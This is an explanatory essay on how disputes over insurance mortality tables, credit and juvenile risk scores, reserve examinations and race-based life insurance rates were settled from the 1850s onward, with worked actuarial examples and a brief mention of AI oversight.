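# How disputes over insurance tables, credit scores, redlining and parole prediction were settled, and what carries over to AI oversight

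## Tables, scores and the four kinds of remedy

Insurers, lenders and parole boards make decisions about individuals from records of what happened to other people. A life insurer prices a policy from the death rate among past policyholders of the same age. A lender grants or refuses a loan partly on how often borrowers with a similar history failed to repay, and some parole boards have compared a prisoner with earlier prisoners who had similar traits. Lawmakers in the United States have intervened since at least 1884, when Massachusetts forbade life insurers to charge black and white customers different premiums. Over the following century they settled on four kinds of remedy: banning particular factors, making firms publish information or open their files, making them give reasons for refusals, and sending in inspectors. Legislators have since written these remedies into rules for automated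 decisions, and the same remedies come up in debates over how to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### How a table sets a price

An experience table shows how often an outcome, such as death, default or a parole violation, occurred among past people with given traits. In life insurance the main trait is age. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 men of a certain age died within a year. If 1,000 men of that age each buy a one-year policy that pays $1,000 at death, the insurer can expect ten claims, or $10,000 in all, and it can meet them if each man pays $10. The price is the death rate, q, times the benefit, B:

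net premium = q × B = 0.010 × $1,000 = $10

*Net Premiums*, a textbook chapter by McGill, Nielson and Jones, defines the net premium as the amount that exactly covers the claims if events follow the projection. The full calculation also includes interest, which makes little difference over a single year. The insurer then adds a loading for its running costs, contingencies and profit. Adding a $3 loading to a $10 net premium brings the customer's bill, the gross premium, to $13.

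The figure of 10 per 1,000 is close to real death rates. The 2001 Commissioners Standard Ordinary table, which the American Council of Life Insurers' *Mortality and Life Expectancy* reprints, has 9.9 deaths per 1,000 for men aged 60 and 8.0 for women. Its makers deliberately set the rates above the deaths they had counted or projected, so the table already includes part of the safety margin. Annuities pay an income until death, so long lives cost the insurer money and the margin lowers the rates instead. The 2012 annuity table in the same publication has only 4.9 deaths per 1,000 for a man of 60. Some of that gap reflects a real difference in death rates, since people who expect to live long are more likely to buy annuities, and some of it is caution. The choice of table also affects prices. *How Life Insurance Works*, an open textbook, uses a rate of 64.19 per 1,000 for a man of 75, which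 makes the net cost of $100,000 of cover $6,419. The 2001 table's rate at that age is 41.9 per 1,000, which would make it $4,190.

Risk classification means sorting people into groups by expected outcome and treating each group differently. Barry and Charpentier (2022) observe in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* that an insurer with no competitors could charge everyone the same average price. With competition, a rival can offer low-risk customers a lower price and leave the first insurer with the high-risk ones, which economists call adverse selection. Pooling two groups in one table raises the price for the safer group, whose members may then leave.

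Few insurers go to the other extreme and price each person on their own record. Kulp explains in *The Rate-Making Process in Property and Casualty Insurance* that one customer's history contains too few losses to be a reliable guide. Insurers can price accident insurance for a factory with thousands of workers largely on its own accidents, but they can't price an individual's life insurance this way because a person dies only once.

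### How a score sorts people

A points score extends the method to several traits at once. The simplest kind gives one point for each trait that went with the outcome in the past and adds up the points. The sociologist Ernest Burgess introduced it for parole in Illinois in 1928. More elaborate versions give each trait its own weight:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where each x records whether, or how much, a person has a trait and each w is its weight. Credit scores apply the same idea to default. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Scores* describes the best-known American one, the FICO score, as a three-digit number by which lenders rank applicants, with higher numbers for lower risk.

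Gottfredson and Snyder (2005), in *The Mathematics of Risk Classification*, show each step in building a risk score. They took the records of 9,476 youths aged 8 to 15 whose cases came to the juvenile court in Phoenix, Arizona, in 1990, and checked who returned with a new complaint within two years. They used 1,924 of the cases to build a nine-item scale, which gives one point for items such as any prior referral to the court, any prior theft referral, or three or more complaints in all. They kept the other 7,552 cases out of the construction as a validation sample, to test whether the score still predicted new complaints. In that sample, 44.7 percent of the youths returned with a new complaint, and the scores divided the sample as follows.

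| Points | Youths | Returned within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,724 | 27.8% |
| 1–3 | 756 | 43.3% |
| 4–5 | 975 | 52.2% |
| 6–7 | 872 | 63.8% |
| 8–9 | 1,225 | 77.3% |

The scale is crude, and its items overlap, so one earlier theft that led to a formal adjudication could add six points to a youth's score. Yet a version with statistically fitted weights did hardly better, with return rates ranging from 22.3 percent in its lowest group to 76.5 percent in its highest.

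A score becomes a decision when somebody picks a cut-off or, as with the federal parole score of 1973, matches ranges of the score to customary prison terms. Suppose the Phoenix court had put every youth with eight or nine points under strict supervision as likely to return. It would have been right about 947 youths and wrong about 278. It would also have missed 2,426 of the 3,373 youths who returned, because they had lower scores. A lower cut-off would have caught more of them, but it would also have put more youths who did not return under strict supervision.

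### What a group rate leaves open

A table can be right about a group and give no clue to which member will die or default. If ten of the thousand men die, the table was correct, and it was equally correct for the ten and for the 990. Better data help less than one might expect. Barry and Charpentier divide the uncertainty about a loss Y into two parts, with Θ standing for a trait that would capture a person's risk perfectly:

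Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

The last term is the part an insurer can use to charge people different prices. The term before it is the chance that remains once everyone's risk is known, and the insurer has to bear it. If a perfect test split the thousand men into 500 with a death rate of 5 per 1,000 and 500 with a rate of 15, the total variance, counting a death as 1 and survival as 0, would be 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The part due to the difference between the halves would be 0.005² = 0.000025. Knowing this threefold difference in risk perfectly would therefore remove about a quarter of one percent of the uncertainty. The Phoenix score accounts for about 15 percent, because returning to court was common and the groups' rates differed widely, but most of the uncertainty about any one youth remains.

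A person's estimated risk also depends on which group is used to calculate it. *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of Sam, whose risk of dying within a year one might estimate from the death rate among people who share selected characteristics with him. But Sam has many characteristics, and a different selection gives a different rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. In medicine, Stern (2010) reports in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that risk models that are each valid can give the same patient very different risks. The tables can still be checked. As *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains, nobody can measure one person's probability, but anybody with enough data can compare a model's average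 prediction for a large group with what happened and reject the model if the two disagree.

### Complaints that recur

The simplest complaint is that the data are wrong. A credit file may contain somebody else's debt, or a table may be based on the wrong population. Gottfredson and Snyder warn that a scale developed in one place and period may fail in another, and that some agencies borrow scales without testing them. Accurate records can also mislead. Barry and Charpentier describe a 1990s model that rated asthma patients as low-risk for pneumonia because hospitals had recognized their high risk and treated them faster.

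Secrecy makes every other complaint harder to raise. Applicants cannot dispute a file if they do not know what is in it, and outsiders who see one refusal at a time cannot find a pattern across thousands of them.

Other objections concern forbidden factors, traits such as race that many people think should not be grounds for a decision, however well they predict. *Managing risk, managing race*, a dissertation on the years 1881 to 1948, follows the explicit use of race through insurers' formulas, parole assessments and the federal manual for mortgage insurance. One such factor can change a person's risk group, as it does in Gottfredson and Snyder's weighted scale. The scale adds 22 points for having any prior referral, plus three for each one, 16 for being male, 11 for not being white and two for each year of age. A white boy of 14 with one prior referral scores 69 and falls into the fourth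 of five risk groups, where 54.5 percent returned. A boy of the same age and record who is not white scores 80 and falls into the highest group, where 76.5 percent returned. The researchers meant this version only for technical staff and wanted race removed before any court used it.

Gottfredson and Snyder argue that leaving race out from the start would not have solved the problem, because the other weights would shift to absorb its effect. The remaining items would then act partly as proxies, permitted factors that correlate with a forbidden one. Neighbourhood is a familiar example, and its familiar abuse is redlining, the refusal or restriction of loans or insurance by neighbourhood, often by its racial make-up. They propose keeping race in the equation while estimating the other weights, then scoring every youth as if they were all the same race, so that the two boys get the same score.

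The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes a test for proxies. Its staff re-estimated a credit-scoring model on people of a single race, because a factor that merely stood in for race would lose its weight there. Scores barely changed, which suggests that the model did not rely much on proxies for race. The same test for age found that the length of a person's credit history was partly a proxy for age but also predicted default in its own right. Even so, Black and Hispanic borrowers had lower scores on average than white borrowers, and *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) notes that current actuarial research treats proxy discrimination and fairness between groups as separate problems.

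Even a table without errors or proxies may turn past disadvantage into a reason for more of it. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, backed by the insurer Prudential, attributed the higher death rate of black Americans to their race, where others would have looked at how they lived. Places Journal's *Black Capitalism and the City* argues that actuaries can do the same harm without Hoffman's theory, by sorting people into groups and treating each group's past disadvantages as a forecast. The juvenile scores are open to this objection. Gottfredson and Snyder list poverty, school failure and the amount of police surveillance among the real causes of racial differences in how often youths return to court, and a youth the police watch more closely will return more often for the same behaviour.

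### Actuarial fairness and the law

Insurers' usual answer is actuarial fairness, the principle that each person should pay according to the expected losses of the group in which the insurer places them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a stricter version, in which person i's premium equals that person's own expected claims, D_i = E(Y_i), and notes that nobody can test it because one person's risk is unobservable. *Better Together?* (2021) contrasts the principle with solidarity, the view that insurance exists to spread the cost of misfortunes that people did not choose. Supporters of actuarial fairness argue that the careful should not pay for the careless. They also warn of adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave rather than subsidize high-risk ones. This second argument applies just as much when the high-risk customers are not to blame for their risk.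 Its strength depends on whether low-risk customers can leave. If one rule binds every insurer, they can do so only by going without cover.

The principle entered American law through fire insurance. *Disparate Impact and Unfairly Discriminatory Insurance Rates* (Miller 2009) traces the early concern to rich and powerful customers who bargained for lower rates than their risk justified. Kansas passed the first modern rate law in 1909 and defined unjust discrimination as charging different rates for "risks of a like kind and hazard". New York followed in 1911, and in 1946 the state insurance commissioners' model bills spread the rule that rates must not be "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". Life insurance stayed outside this system, and states controlled its rates only indirectly, through the reserves that companies had to hold (Kulp).

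The formula governs prices within a class but leaves open which classes an insurer may draw. Congress confirmed the states' power over insurance in 1945, but its act does not define unfair discrimination, according to *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (2022). State laws came to use the phrase in two senses, which Birnbaum separates in *Addressing Systemic Racism in Insurance* (2020). A distinction may be unfair because it has no actuarial basis, or because it rests on race, religion or national origin, regardless of the statistics.

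Some laws also treat a neutral rule as discrimination, without proof of intent, if it burdens a protected group more heavily than others. This is called disparate impact, and the Supreme Court established it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. By Miller's account, a plaintiff first shows a significantly heavier burden, the firm may then show a business necessity, and the plaintiff can still win by pointing to another practice that would serve the firm as well with less harm. Federal hiring guidelines of 1978 offered a rule of thumb for the first step, that the protected group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the majority's. If an employer hires 60 percent of majority applicants, hiring 50 percent of minority applicants passes because it is 83 percent of the majority rate, while hiring 45 percent fails because it is 75 percent.

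Miller, an actuary, thinks the test would wreck insurance pricing, because no protected group is spread evenly across any set of risk classes, so every factor would be suspect. That seems too strong, since he himself describes a defence of necessity. It is harder to say whether accuracy alone should satisfy that defence, and this became the main issue in the dispute over sex-based rates.

### The four remedies

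Judging whether a remedy worked requires some idea of what would have happened without it, and often nobody knows. When Congress asked how credit scoring had affected borrowers, the Federal Reserve found little direct evidence, partly because lenders had adopted scoring decades earlier.

A ban on a factor forbids a decision-maker to use a trait such as race. It works if people who differ only in that trait get the same terms, if any part of the gap between groups that came from using the trait closes, and if firms keep serving the group. A law can achieve one of these without the others. Bouk, in *The Requirements of Risk*, finds that six Northern state legislatures banned race discrimination by life insurers before 1900, but that the victory was shallow because insurers kept reasoning about differences in risk as they had before, which eventually undermined the laws. Barry and Charpentier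 describe a dilemma in the European ban on pricing insurance by sex. If insurers ignore sex, other variables capture the difference and average prices for men and women still differ. If insurers use sex to equalize the averages, a man and a woman who are otherwise identical pay different prices. Whoever writes a ban therefore has to choose between equal terms for otherwise identical people and equal averages across groups.

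Disclosure is a duty to publish information or to show people their own files. Access to files works if people find mistakes, firms correct them, and the files become more accurate overall. Publication needs a reader with some leverage, such as a regulator, a newspaper or a neighbourhood group, and it works if the firm changes its conduct because of what that reader finds. Counting published reports or answered requests measures only compliance.

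When a firm refuses someone credit or another benefit, an adverse action notice tells them where the information came from or what the reasons were. With a points score, the honest reasons are the items that lost the applicant the most points. The notice has worked if the stated reasons are the ones that decided the case and are specific enough for the person to correct an error or improve their chances next time. Even true reasons may be of limited use. Every item on the nine-point Phoenix scale describes a youth's record or the case already before the court, so a youth could do nothing to lower the score except find and correct an error, such as a charge for someone else's theft.

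In an examination, an official with legal power to enter and demand records inspects a firm's books, files or systems. In an audit, someone who did not do the work checks it against a stated standard, with or without such powers. Either has worked if it finds faults that the firm had hidden or overlooked, early enough to matter, and the firm then fixes them. A clean report is weak evidence by itself, since a careless examiner can also produce one. The standard also limits what an audit can find. Gottfredson and Snyder did a small audit of their own scale by testing it on a validation sample. The scale's correlation with later returns held up, at 0.38 against 0.39 in the construction sample, but the test could not show whether the scale was fair.

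Access to data matters as much. Credit records do not include race, and at the time of the Federal Reserve's study, federal law generally barred lenders from asking about it on non-mortgage applications. To learn how scores differed by race, Federal Reserve staff had to match 301,536 credit records with Social Security data, which an ordinary auditor could not have done.

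## Life insurance reserves and the first state examiners, 1858–1906

In the 1850s nobody outside an American life insurer could easily tell whether it held enough money to pay its future claims, and a customer who missed one premium could lose everything already paid in. Massachusetts addressed both problems between 1858 and 1861 by having a mathematician value every policy sold in the state. His system made it hard for a company to hide a shortage of reserves. It gave less protection to people who stopped paying, and the frauds exposed in New York in 1905 went undetected under it and the systems that copied it.

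### Why a level premium builds a reserve

Under the one-year policy of the previous section, each year's premiums pay that year's claims. Most life policies of the period instead ran until death and charged a level premium, the same sum every year. Because the risk of dying rises with age, a level premium is too high for the early years and too low for the late ones. The insurer must keep the early excess to cover the later shortfall, and this money is the policy's reserve.

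Suppose 1,000 people each buy a three-year policy for $1,000 of cover, and 10 of them die in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. Claims come to $60,000. A thousand people pay the first premium, 990 the second and 970 the third, or 2,960 payments in all. Leaving out interest and running costs, the level premium is $60,000 ÷ 2,960, or $20.27.

| Year | Premiums | Claims | Left at year's end | Per survivor |
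|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,270 | $10,000 | $10,270 | $10.37 |
| 2 | $20,068 | $20,000 | $10,338 | $10.66 |
| 3 | $19,662 | $30,000 | $0 | – |

The $10,270 left after the first year looks like profit, but an insurer that spent it could not pay the third year's claims. An examiner can work out the same figure by looking forward:

reserve = expected future claims − expected future net premiums = $50,000 − (1,960 × $20.27) = $10,270

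The reserve on a policy grows large over a lifetime. At the New England Mutual in 1859, the reserve was 2 percent of the amount insured on policies sold that year and 27 percent on policies from 1844.

The formula counts only net premiums, and the first big dispute was over that choice. Suppose the insurer charges $25 and has just $3,000 left after the first year. Its remaining customers will pay 1,960 × $25, or $49,000, so it can say it has $52,000 to cover $50,000 of claims. But $9,270 of those premiums is loading, which it needs to pay for agents and offices. Without the loading, it is $7,270 short.

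### Wright's valuations

Elizur Wright had taught mathematics and worked for the American Anti-Slavery Society before he turned to insurance. Until then, according to the Library of Congress (2012), people valued policies largely by guessing from how healthy the insured person looked. Wright published valuation tables in 1853, and Agency Checklists, an insurance news site, credits him with the Massachusetts act of 1858 requiring every life insurer's policies to be valued yearly. He then served as a commissioner until 1866.

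Elizur Wright's own account shows that the 1858 act was weaker than reference works suggest. Infoplease's *Wright, Elizur*, for example, says the act forced companies to hold reserves. In the Massachusetts *Fifth Annual Report of the Insurance Commissioners*, dated January 1860, Wright and his colleague George Sargent report that the International Life Assurance Society of London held 36.1 percent of the reserve its policies required, while every American company they valued held at least 102 percent. The commissioners could not bar the society because it had filed its returns and paid its taxes. They asked the legislature for a stronger law in September 1859, but it did nothing.

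The society's directors did not deny the shortfall but argued that premiums still to come would cover every claim, the gross-premium argument in the example above. Wright and Sargent answered that this could be true only if the society stopped paying dividends and cut its expenses far below anything known in life insurance. They printed the society's defence in full in their appendix. In November the society declined to send further returns, which finally allowed the commissioners to stop its agents from selling. It went into liquidation in 1869.

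The same report has a table comparing the reserve each of sixteen companies held with the reserve it needed. Together they held 126 percent of what they needed. Two new companies from New York fell well short, the Equitable at 50 percent and the Guardian at 69. But the percentages left out shareholders' capital, which the commissioners thought a proper support for a company's first two or three years, so a reader who looked only at these figures would have misjudged the two companies.

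### What a lapsed policyholder was owed

Under the old contracts, a policyholder could lose a large reserve by paying one premium late. In *Shaw v. Berkshire Life Insurance* (1869), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied that rule to a policy written before the law changed and held that a missed premium had ended it before the insured person died. Customers who gave up a policy while it was still in force usually received 66 to 75 percent of the reserve, according to Wright and Sargent.

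The commissioners' remedy was to use the reserve to buy further insurance. Their example is a man who insured himself for $1,000 at 25, paid 26 yearly premiums and missed the next. His reserve would be $299.10. Their 1859 bill applied four-fifths of it, $239.30, to temporary cover for the full $1,000, which at age 51 would last 14 years and 146 days. If he died within that time, the company would have to pay the $1,000. The remaining fifth was for expenses and bad luck.

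The companies objected that healthy people would be the ones to stop paying, leaving the insurer with the sick. Wright and Sargent replied that people also lapse through misfortune, illness or forgetfulness, and that the dying are often the most hopeful about their health. The companies also said the sums were too hard to calculate, so the commissioners published a table of them and sent copies to actuaries on both sides of the Atlantic. The commissioners also wanted the change because profits from forfeited policies could keep an insolvent company looking sound.

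The legislature passed such a law in 1861. The idea spread slowly. The Maine Legislature adopted a version in 1877 for policies at least three years old, and by the time of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Knapp v. Homeopathic Mutual Life Insurance Company* (1886), at least one insurer had written the four-fifths formula into its contracts. The Massachusetts law covered less than many residents believed. Julius Clarke, a later commissioner, wrote in the state's *Nineteenth Annual Report of the Insurance Commissioner* (1874) that it bound only companies chartered by the state. In 1881 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court enforced it against an insurer that had accepted it as a condition of doing business with residents, but an 1877 act had by then exempted companies from other states. A replacement law of 1880 required payment in cash.

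Forfeitures did not fall. In 1859 holders forfeited about 850 of the 38,231 whole-life policies in force at the start of the year in Massachusetts-registered companies, or 2.2 percent. In 1873 they forfeited 62,214 of about 720,000, or 8.6 percent. The comparison is rough because the business had grown enormously, new customers are the most likely to quit, and the law did not cover most of the 1873 policies.

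The terms for people who surrendered their policies had not improved much by 1904 either. The Boston lawyer Louis Brandeis, in *Life Insurance* (1905), calculated that the Mutual Life of New York paid them 63 percent of the reserve, slightly less than Wright had reported as usual 45 years earlier. Policies generally had no surrender value until the customer had paid for three full years. Holders of industrial insurance, small policies sold door to door to workers for weekly premiums, fared worst. Of the industrial policies that ended in 1904, only one in twelve at the Metropolitan and one in thirteen at the Prudential ended because the insured person died or the policy ran its full term. Brandeis blamed the cost of agents, whose commissions rewarded selling policies that buyers could not afford to keep.

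### Many states, one company

By the 1860s large insurers were selling in many states and were regulated by each one, and some of their leaders wanted federal regulation instead. Heen's *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (2009) gives three reasons why they failed. New York's insurance commissioner opposed the plan. The Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia*, a case from its 1868 term, that an insurance policy was not a transaction in commerce, which left regulation to the states. And in 1871 the state commissioners formed a national convention, which gave them a way to make their rules more uniform.

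The convention took up valuation immediately. William Barnes, a former head of New York's insurance department, addressed the question for one of its committees in *Paper on an Uniform Standard of Mortality and Interest* (1871). The states were slow to agree. Massachusetts assumed that reserves would earn 4 percent, while New York assumed 4½ percent and used a different mortality table. As a result, for the same 41 companies at the end of 1873, Massachusetts required $309.1 million in reserves and New York required $284.6 million. The commissioners also tried in 1871 to introduce a single form for annual statements, and they were still working on it in 1874.

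Clarke thought separate state regulation had an advantage because a company that wanted to sell everywhere had to meet the strictest state's standard, and each department was a check on the others. Three English actuaries agreed in an opinion obtained by the Equitable. Clarke admitted, however, that a company unable to meet a high standard could retreat to states with a lower one.

### The failures of the 1870s

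In 1863 the country had fewer than thirty life insurers. About a hundred more opened over the next six years, many of them paying agents heavily to win customers. Between 1867 and 1873, 31 companies left Massachusetts. Clarke traced them and found that 23 had transferred their policies to other insurers, three had failed outright and five were still selling in states with looser rules. The 31 companies that left had spent an average of 52 percent of their receipts on expenses, compared with 24 percent for the 41 that stayed.

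He observed that failing the 4 percent valuation was usually the first clear sign that a company was in trouble, and that withdrawing from the state was generally fatal. This is good evidence that the valuation detected weak companies, but weaker evidence that it protected their customers, because a company that could no longer sell in Massachusetts still held the policies it had already sold there. Most of these companies ended in what the trade called amalgamation, the transfer of all their policies to another insurer. The promoters made money when customers gave up their policies, and Clarke described how they encouraged it. They treated a policy as forfeited if the premium came an hour late, where the old company had allowed thirty days, and offered surrender payments too small to buy cover elsewhere. An 1874 Massachusetts act required the commissioner's permission for such transfers,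 but only by companies chartered in the state.

Some companies also looked strong until shortly before they collapsed. By the 1870s the published ratio counted shareholders' capital as an asset, and many of the 31 showed between 133 and more than 200 percent of the required reserve when they left. They were spending that capital on agents. Clarke therefore gave more weight to expenses, and found that the Mutual Life had counted customers' dividends as new premium income, which lowered its reported expense ratio from 14.3 percent to 8.8.

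### What examiners missed before 1905

The next scandal began with a quarrel among the officers of the Equitable, by then one of the country's three largest life insurers. According to EBSCO's *Armstrong Committee Examines the Insurance Industry*, a committee of the New York legislature under Senator William Armstrong took evidence from August to December 1905, with Charles Evans Hughes, later Chief Justice of the United States, as its counsel.

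Brandeis described the accounting tricks that life insurers were found to have used. Annual statements reported a company's position on a single known date, so a company could rearrange its holdings beforehand. The New York Life, which held $4 million of bonds in a failing shipping combine, "sold" $800,000 of them to J. P. Morgan & Co. on December 31, 1903, and took them back on January 2, so that its sworn statement to the state departments understated the holding. To hide its stocks from the Prussian government, it recorded a sale to two minor employees, one of them a messenger paid $600 a year, who signed notes for $3,357,000. Other companies' officers kept secret ledgers and entered political spending under real estate.

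It is less certain why the departments had not found this sooner. A teaching case from the University of Oxford holds that they enforced reporting laws but lacked the resources to regulate the largest insurers. Others suspected corruption. A *New York Times* article of December 1, 1905, reprinted by the blogger stevenwarran (2011), reported testimony from a Canadian inquiry alleging that Louis Payn, a former New York superintendent, had received $40,000 from an insurer in connection with his examiners' report on it. Brandeis thought many departments inefficient and some "doubtless corrupt". Yet he recalled that around 1902 the Massachusetts commissioner had insisted that the Prudential's policyholders be protected from its dealings with an allied trust company. In 1905 the Prudential's president, then a senator, introduced a bill to replace state licences with a federal one, which suggests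 that the company did not control every state department.

The committee reported early in 1906. Its recommendations included yearly dividends, settlement of claims within thirty days, lower salaries, fair elections of officers and a ban on controlling subsidiary companies, according to the New Zealand Herald's *New York Insurance Inquiry* (1906). New York put the proposals into eight statutes that year. The most disputed change restricted deferred-dividend policies, under which an insurer held back customers' dividends for years and then divided them among those still paying. Brandeis called the fund a "blind pool", since managers could raid it without accounting for it each year. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch argued in 1987 that these policies were a sound and popular way to save, and that the legislature had suppressed a useful product because of its managers'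 misconduct. Their argument has force, since yearly accounting would have met Brandeis's main complaint without ending the product, though a customer who lapsed would still have lost his share to the others.

### How much examination achieved

Examination succeeded at the task it was designed for. By 1905, critics of the largest insurers were complaining about how much money the companies held beyond their reserves. Growth and good investments were partly responsible, and no record shows how many companies would have failed without examiners. Still, Massachusetts had identified the International's shortfall ten years before the company closed.

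A fixed standard settled much of the dispute over reserves. Once the law named the mortality table and the interest rate, anyone with the policy data could repeat the calculation, so a company could dispute only the law itself. Because the standard measured only whether premiums and assets would cover claims, an insurer with race-based rates could pass an examination. Separate laws, such as the Massachusetts act of 1884, were needed to forbid such rates.

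Access to the books also mattered. Clarke's department recalculated the reserve on each of 753,071 policies and accepted no company's own figure, and his deputy spent much of the year inspecting insurers at their home offices. The frauds of 1903 involved assets, which the departments took largely from sworn year-end statements. Armstrong's committee got further because it could question officers under oath about particular transactions.

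Wright learned in 1859 that a correct valuation was only a published warning if the state had no power over a company's licence. Later Massachusetts law stopped a company from issuing new policies when its assets fell below the standard, and companies arranged their affairs to avoid this or left the state. But the threat worked only on companies that wanted new customers. It did not deter a company that had decided to sell out, so it gave the least protection to that company's existing policyholders, who had the most money at stake.

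## Race-based life insurance rates, from 1881 to the settlements of the 2000s

In March 1881 John Dryden, secretary of the Prudential, sent the company's agents new terms for black customers. On policies issued from March 28, a black adult would get a third less cover than a white adult for the same weekly premium, and so pay 50 percent more for each dollar of cover. A black child would get the same cover as a white child, but for five cents a week instead of three. Heen reports that Dryden gave the "excessive mortality" of black customers as his reason.

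Until then, the Prudential and Metropolitan Life had both charged black and white customers the same. Metropolitan Life stopped insuring black applicants shortly before Dryden's order and resumed later in 1881, also at two-thirds of the white benefit. Both companies sold industrial insurance, small policies that mainly paid for a last illness and a funeral, and these were the first policies many former slaves could afford. Black and white death rates did differ, and the dispute was over whether an insurer could charge every black customer for the difference. *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance* (Gale, Logue and colleagues, 2022) puts the gap in life expectancy between white and non-white Americans at 14.6 years at the start of the twentieth century.

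### The Massachusetts act of 1884

Julius Chappelle, the only black member of the Massachusetts House, introduced a bill against the new rates in 1884. A year earlier the Supreme Court had struck down the federal guarantee of equal access to inns, theatres and transport, and black politicians in the North were asking their own states to replace it. Supporters of laws like Chappelle's argued that insurance was also a service open to the public. T. McCants Stewart, a New York lawyer who supported such laws, wrote in the *New York Age* in 1890 that an officer of the Equitable had offered him a policy by letter. When the officer came to Stewart's office and saw that he was black, he told Stewart he could not have the white rate.

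The insurers' allies replied that the rates were a matter of business. John Tarbox, the state's insurance commissioner, complained in an 1887 report to the legislature that "the law forbids a proper distinction". He argued that if people with shorter lives paid the same as everyone else, the others would bear part of their costs. The arithmetic behind this principle, called actuarial fairness, is sound, but it does not explain why insurers should group customers by race when they could have sorted them by occupation, housing or health.

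Heen reprints the act, which was plainly written with the 1881 order in mind. It barred insurers from distinguishing between white and black people in premiums or rates, and from reducing the sum paid at a black customer's death. A company could not charge black customers more than white customers of the same age, sex, health and "prospect of longevity". That last phrase was vague, and an insurer might have argued that no black customer had the same prospects as a white one. Tarbox did not read it that way, since he objected that the act compelled equal terms. In 1887 the legislature also outlawed clauses in which a black customer agreed to accept less than the full amount.

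The act also allowed black applicants whom a company refused to demand a certificate from the company physician who had examined them. The physician had to state that colour was not the reason, and that the refusal was based solely on health and expected lifespan, on grounds that would apply equally to a white person of the same age and sex. This was an early requirement to give reasons for a refusal, ninety years before Congress imposed one on lenders.

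The certificate had serious faults as a notice to the applicant. The legislature had fixed the wording, so the physician could sign it without naming an illness, and the applicant would learn nothing that could be corrected or disputed. The physician also worked for the company. And the certificate assumed a medical examination, which the Prudential's early industrial policies did not require. Its one strength was that a physician who had found an applicant healthy would have to sign a false statement or admit that race had decided the case. Heen's history records nobody who obtained a certificate. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 122*, in force in 2026, keeps the ban and the certificate almost word for word, with a maximum fine of $100.

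### Selling without soliciting

Connecticut passed a similar law in 1887, Ohio in 1889, New York in 1891, Michigan in 1893 and Minnesota in 1895. The companies protested, then told their agents in those states to stop seeking black customers. The laws did not require companies to seek business, and industrial insurance depended on door-to-door agents. The Prudential stopped soliciting black customers nationwide. In 1900 its statistician wrote that it still accepted their applications at the ordinary price but insured comparatively few black people.

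The best measurement of this practice comes from John Hancock, the third of the large industrial insurers. An actuary who testified for the company in a later lawsuit reported that it had never set separate rates by race, but that until about 1953 it did not solicit black customers and paid agents no commission on policies sold to them. Black customers bought about 550,000 of the roughly 70 million industrial policies it sold up to 1967, less than 1 percent. About 400,000 of those dated from 1954 or later, which leaves roughly 150,000 for the previous three-quarters of a century. Metropolitan kept selling to black customers on worse terms, and they made up 12.5 percent of its industrial policyholders between 1911 and 1916. The two companies may have worked in different places, so the comparison is rough. But the Hancock figures came from the company's own witness, who had no reason to understate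 its sales to black customers.

Black-owned organisations served part of the market that the large companies had left. The True Reformers, a benevolent society in Richmond, Virginia, paid out nearly $3 million in sickness and death benefits between 1881 and the failure of its bank in 1910. Several former members later founded or ran insurance companies, including North Carolina Mutual. By 1939 there were 67 black-founded insurers with about 8,000 employees. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal surveyed them for his study of American race relations. He admired their effort but thought a segregated system was a poor substitute for fair treatment by the large companies. The smaller firms found it hard to raise capital, partly because of a book by the Prudential's statistician.

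### Hoffman's *Race Traits*

Frederick Hoffman, a German immigrant who had lived in the South, published *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* in 1896. He found that black death rates were nearly twice white rates in most age groups. He attributed the difference to inborn traits and low morals, and concluded that schools, charity and public programmes could not change it. History News Network quotes his forecast that black Americans were headed toward "gradual extinction" and describes his view that they had been better off enslaved. *Race and Mortality*, a 1902 note in a medical journal, cites his figure that consumption killed black adults at nearly four times the white rate, and his conclusion that equal insurance rates would be "the height of folly".

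Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, answered Hoffman in 1897. Miller pointed out sampling problems in the 1890 census, which Hoffman had relied on, and argued that Hoffman had not allowed enough for living conditions. A death rate is deaths divided by population, so an undercount raises it. If 20 people die in a town of 1,000 and the census finds only 900 residents, the rate comes out at 22 per 1,000 instead of 20. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois reviewed the book the same year and observed that white populations in several European cities had death rates just as high. Heen adds that Hoffman was inconsistent, because in later work he traced cancer and tuberculosis in the general population to social and economic conditions but did not extend that explanation to black Americans.

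An insurer can forecast deaths from an experience table without knowing their causes, so it could have used Hoffman's figures and ignored his theory. The causes matter in deciding whether insurers could use a better factor than race. If black customers died younger because of crowded housing, dangerous work and poor medical care, an insurer could ask about those things, and a healthy black clerk would pay what a healthy white clerk paid. Those questions would be pointless if race itself were the cause. The dissertation *Managing risk, managing race* finds that leading actuaries knew by about 1900 that slavery and its aftermath had distributed risk unequally.

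The practice continued after Hoffman was refuted. Bouk argues that early twentieth-century insurers developed new scientific justifications for it, distinct from the older racism, and became centres for the statistical study of black mortality.

### Metropolitan's terms, 1894–1939

Metropolitan briefly abandoned its race-based rates. It already required every black applicant to have a full medical examination, and in 1894 it began charging those who passed the same premium as white customers. It also resumed soliciting black customers in states that had banned race-based rates. Those states by then included New York, its home state, so the laws may have contributed to the change, although the company's historian attributed it to careful selection of applicants.

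Metropolitan's equal rates lasted thirteen years. In 1907 the industry adopted a mortality table built from the company's own industrial policies, and the underlying data again showed much higher death rates among black customers. The company's historian wrote in 1947 that continuing with equal rates "would have been discrimination against the whites". Metropolitan instead created "substandard" plans, with their own cash values and dividends, alongside the standard ones. Agents got no commission for issuing standard policies to black customers.

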